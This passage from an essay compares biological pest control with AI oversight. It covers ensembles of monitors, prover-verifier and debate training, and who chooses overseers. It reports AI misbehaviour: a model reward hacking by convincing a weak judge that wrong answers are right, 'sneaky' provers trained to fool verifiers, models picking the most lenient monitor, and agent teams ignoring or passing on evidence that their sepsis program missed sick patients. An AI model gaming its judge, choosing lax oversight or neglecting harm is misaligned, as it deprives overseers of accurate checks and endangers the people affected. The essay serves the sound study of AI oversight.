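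The biological and AI evidence partly conflict. In the simulations of weevils and wasps, a second wasp helped only if it could change. Gorbett and colleagues found that accuracy mattered more than difference, but the claims in their study stayed the same, while the simulated weevils had hundreds of generations to adapt.

Both results may therefore be right for their own conditions. An owner guarding against ordinary mistakes should choose the most accurate overseers. If an attacker can adapt, even a 1% joint miss rate describes only the first attempt, because an attacker who finds an action that both monitors miss can repeat it. Having overseers that differ from each other and can change then matters more than having the most accurate ones.

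### How many to use

If two overseers are better than one, nine might seem better still. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. If *k* judges have an average correlation of *r* between their errors, then

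effective number of independent votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Five would have been equivalent to 2.0, and adding more similar judges could never raise the total above 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives the same kind of limit for any set of judges whose errors stay positively correlated.

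The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On two further sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong about one time in eleven. People often disagree about these questions too, so the error rates would probably be lower on clearer ones. The correlation between the judges' errors is harder to attribute to the questions, because Kohli found that their difficulty accounted for only a small part of the panel's shortfall on the main task.

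Legal questions gave a similar result. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. A majority vote discards correct answers that only a minority of models give. An owner can recover more of them by sending disagreements to a stronger check, although that check must then handle more false alarms.

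Denoth, Frid and Myers reviewed programmes that released several control organisms against the same pest, and reported in 2002 that a single species was usually responsible for the successes. Trying several candidates can be worthwhile because it improves the odds of finding a good one. Each extra species released in the field adds a risk to non-target species, whereas an AI developer can compare candidate overseers before deployment and deploy only the best one.

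Adding overseers may also make each one less careful. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied this in teams of AI agents doing ordinary work. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people. Treating 27 at $4,000 each and discharging the rest at $500 each costs an average of $1,445 per patient.

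The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost. A team of one manager and eight programmers chose less safely than a single agent running the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and between one and five points with two less capable models.

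The cause seems to have been *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, and when they noticed that it was missing sick patients, they more often ignored the problem or passed it on. Each agent stuck to its own assignment, which is usually what developers want.

Several obvious remedies did not reliably help, including having agents review each other's work, either generally or specifically for safety, and telling every programmer to take responsibility for the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped some models. The most reliable remedy combined a written statement of what safety required with a *safety lead*, one programmer responsible for the whole system and free to change any file. The table shows the average gain over an ordinary team, and how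 much of that gain came from agents testing the program, noticing harm and trying to fix it.

| Arrangement | More sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Share of the gain explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 84% |
| Group chat | 13, not clearly above zero | 74% |
| Safety lead | 26 | 76% |
| Safety document | 15 | 6% |
| Safety lead and document | 32 | 62% |

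The safety document apparently worked differently, by making each programmer more cautious, which would explain why it added to the effect of the safety lead.

The pattern across models changed in a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, and diffusion of responsibility explained less of the difference. A good result on one task is therefore weak evidence about the next. All the teams used Claude models, and they were carrying out a task rather than overseeing another system. Still, if five monitors each check one part of a system, they could easily all leave checking the whole to another monitor. An owner who uses several monitors should make one of them responsible for the final result and give it the authority to act.

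Biology has no real equivalent. Parasitic wasps also attack fewer pests each when they are crowded, but this happens because they get in each other's way, and putting one in charge would not reduce that interference.

### What verdicts may influence

An overseer's verdict can be used to stop an action, decide whether to release a model, or reward a model during training. Using the verdict as a reward creates the most selection pressure. Biological control suggests avoiding this, because it favours behaviour that escapes detection. Some researchers have instead tried to design training so that the policed system earns the most reward by being easy to check.

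*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment of this kind at OpenAI. A large model, the prover, solved school mathematics problems, and a much smaller one, the verifier, estimated whether each solution was right. In every round, the researchers trained the verifier on a mixture of right and wrong solutions, then trained the prover in two roles. They rewarded the "helpful" prover for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and the "sneaky" prover for wrong solutions that convinced it.

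These rewards are meant to lead to a good equilibrium. Suppose the verifier commits to a way of judging, and the sneaky prover then responds as well as it can. If the verifier would accept some wrong solution, the sneaky prover will find it and the verifier will lose reward. A verifier that accepts every correct solution and no wrong ones loses nothing, so it can't do better by changing. Kirchner and colleagues proved that, for ideal players, an equilibrium of this kind exists exactly when the prover is always right and the verifier can't be fooled. Real models only approximate ideal players, and the training needs problems with known answers.

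The sneaky prover is essential. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) analyses a similar game and finds that without a sneaky player, the helpful player offers the easiest evidence and the judge's standard for accepting it falls to zero, which is also an equilibrium but a useless one.

In OpenAI's experiment, the verifiers became harder to fool over several rounds, and people with 45 seconds per solution became better at checking the helpful prover's work. Verifiers with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power worked well, but training was unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, perhaps because the prover could predict its mistakes too easily. This is another reason for an owner not to use a copy of an AI system to oversee it.

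The method also made the prover less accurate. It solved about 60% of the problems, while a model trained only to get the right answer solved about 80%. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided this loss by using two models. One solves the problem, and the other rewrites the solution so that a verifier can check it, without changing the answer. The solver was right 57.0% of the time and the rewritten solutions 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a single model trained to do both. They used small models and did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

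In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tried a related method at Google DeepMind with more capable models. They trained a model on hard mathematics problems, rewarding it only on the verdicts of a weaker, fixed judge. The model soon learned to convince the judge that wrong answers were correct, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. In a second version, the same model also played a critic that argued against each solution before the judge decided.

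With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6%, closing 45% of the gap to the 77.3% the model reached when trained on the true answers. More importantly, accuracy then stayed near its peak. An owner without an answer key can't tell when accuracy starts to fall, so a method that keeps working is safer than one that requires stopping at the right moment. In early trials, the critic won almost every contest by writing at great length, so the researchers capped its criticisms at 150 words.

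These results conflict with the simplest lesson from biology, that selection by an overseer mostly produces evasion. A developer can reward a model for being easy to check, which has no direct equivalent in biological control. The closest is to change the pest's surroundings, for instance by growing Italian ryegrass, on which the weevils remain exposed to the wasp. But all three experiments used mathematics, where a correct answer is easy to define. Nobody has comparable evidence for tasks such as spotting deception, and anyone who trains a model on a monitor's verdicts still needs another monitor that is kept out of training.

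Lasting changes to an AI system need especially careful review. Dong and colleagues point out that when a system modifies itself, the problem shifts from choosing a good candidate to controlling which changes persist. Mistakenly approving a new memory or tool can affect every later version of the system, whereas mistakenly approving a command affects one session. An overseer with a narrow scope could reasonably approve commands on its own and refer lasting changes to a person.

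### What stays with people

Overseers that agree may all be wrong, and more agreement won't expose the mistake. Gorbett and colleagues found that asking about a claim and its opposite separately catches some of these mistakes. If two models both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and also that it is larger, we can tell that both have made a mistake without knowing which claim is true. But if both reject the true claim and accept the false one, their answers look as consistent as correct ones. The researchers proved that nobody can work out how often this happens from unlabelled verdicts alone. People therefore have to check a sample themselves, or build tests whose answers they already know.

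A classifier can help choose which claims to check. Gorbett and colleagues took claims that two models had both accepted and trained a classifier to rank them by how likely they were to be false. Depending on the dataset, 31% to 48% of the highest-ranked tenth were false, compared with 5% to 18% of a random sample. The classifier did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of claims, so some claims should still be chosen at random.

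People should also decide which overseer applies. *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that most models, when allowed to choose, picked the most lenient monitor available. Neither the policed system nor a coordinating agent that gains from finishing quickly should have a say in the choice.

Whether people should also judge disputed cases is less clear. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that hearing a debate helped human judges but not weaker AI ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that it helped weak AI judges too. Earlier results were also mixed, and debate seemed to help most when the debaters had read something the judge had not. It therefore makes sense to send expensive or irreversible cases to people, if there are few enough of them. When Anthropic's testers had to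 approve everything, they let through most of the dangerous commands slipped into their sessions.

In biological control, people make nearly all the important decisions before the release, because they can make few afterwards. Armand-Delille alone made the decision to release for most of western Europe. The evidence from AI adds little about who should decide, so the case for consulting everyone a monitor will affect rests mainly on examples like his and on fairness.

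### Whether the advice needs biology

An engineer might object that none of this requires examples from biology. Engineers have long used backup parts of different designs, kept test data separate from training data and tried out new equipment on a small scale first. They have also long known that separately built systems can share errors. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment with 27 programs that students had written separately to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their faults had been unrelated.

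Security engineers, like biologists, plan for adaptation, since burglars and hackers change their methods in response to defenses. The objection is largely right, because someone who knew security engineering and the AI experiments could reach almost all the advice in this section without reading about biological control.

| Advice | How engineers already put it | What the biological record adds |
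|---|---|---|
| Choose an overseer that can keep up | Update and retest regularly | A case in which control held for about seven years and then declined |
| Use overseers that fail differently | Use backups of different designs | Experiments in which variety helped only if it included something that worked |
| Keep some verdicts out of training | Keep test data separate | The idea of a refuge |
| Look for harm to bystanders | Run trials and release in stages | Harm that first appeared decades after the release |

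Biology mainly adds longer records. Most of the AI experiments ran for days or weeks, and Anthropic's monitors have been in wide use only briefly, while the weevil records cover 21 years and the rabbit records more than 70. These records can't be used to predict how fast an AI system will change, but they give good reason to doubt that a first year without problems shows that oversight will keep working.

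The refuge is the only design advice here that comes from biology and has no obvious engineering equivalent and no direct evidence from AI. A developer could test it with little compute by training two copies of a small model, monitoring every task for one and leaving a tenth of the tasks unmonitored for the other, then comparing how often each disguises its cheating. If the refuge made no difference, biology would still be a useful source of long case histories, but there would be little reason to consult it for new designs.
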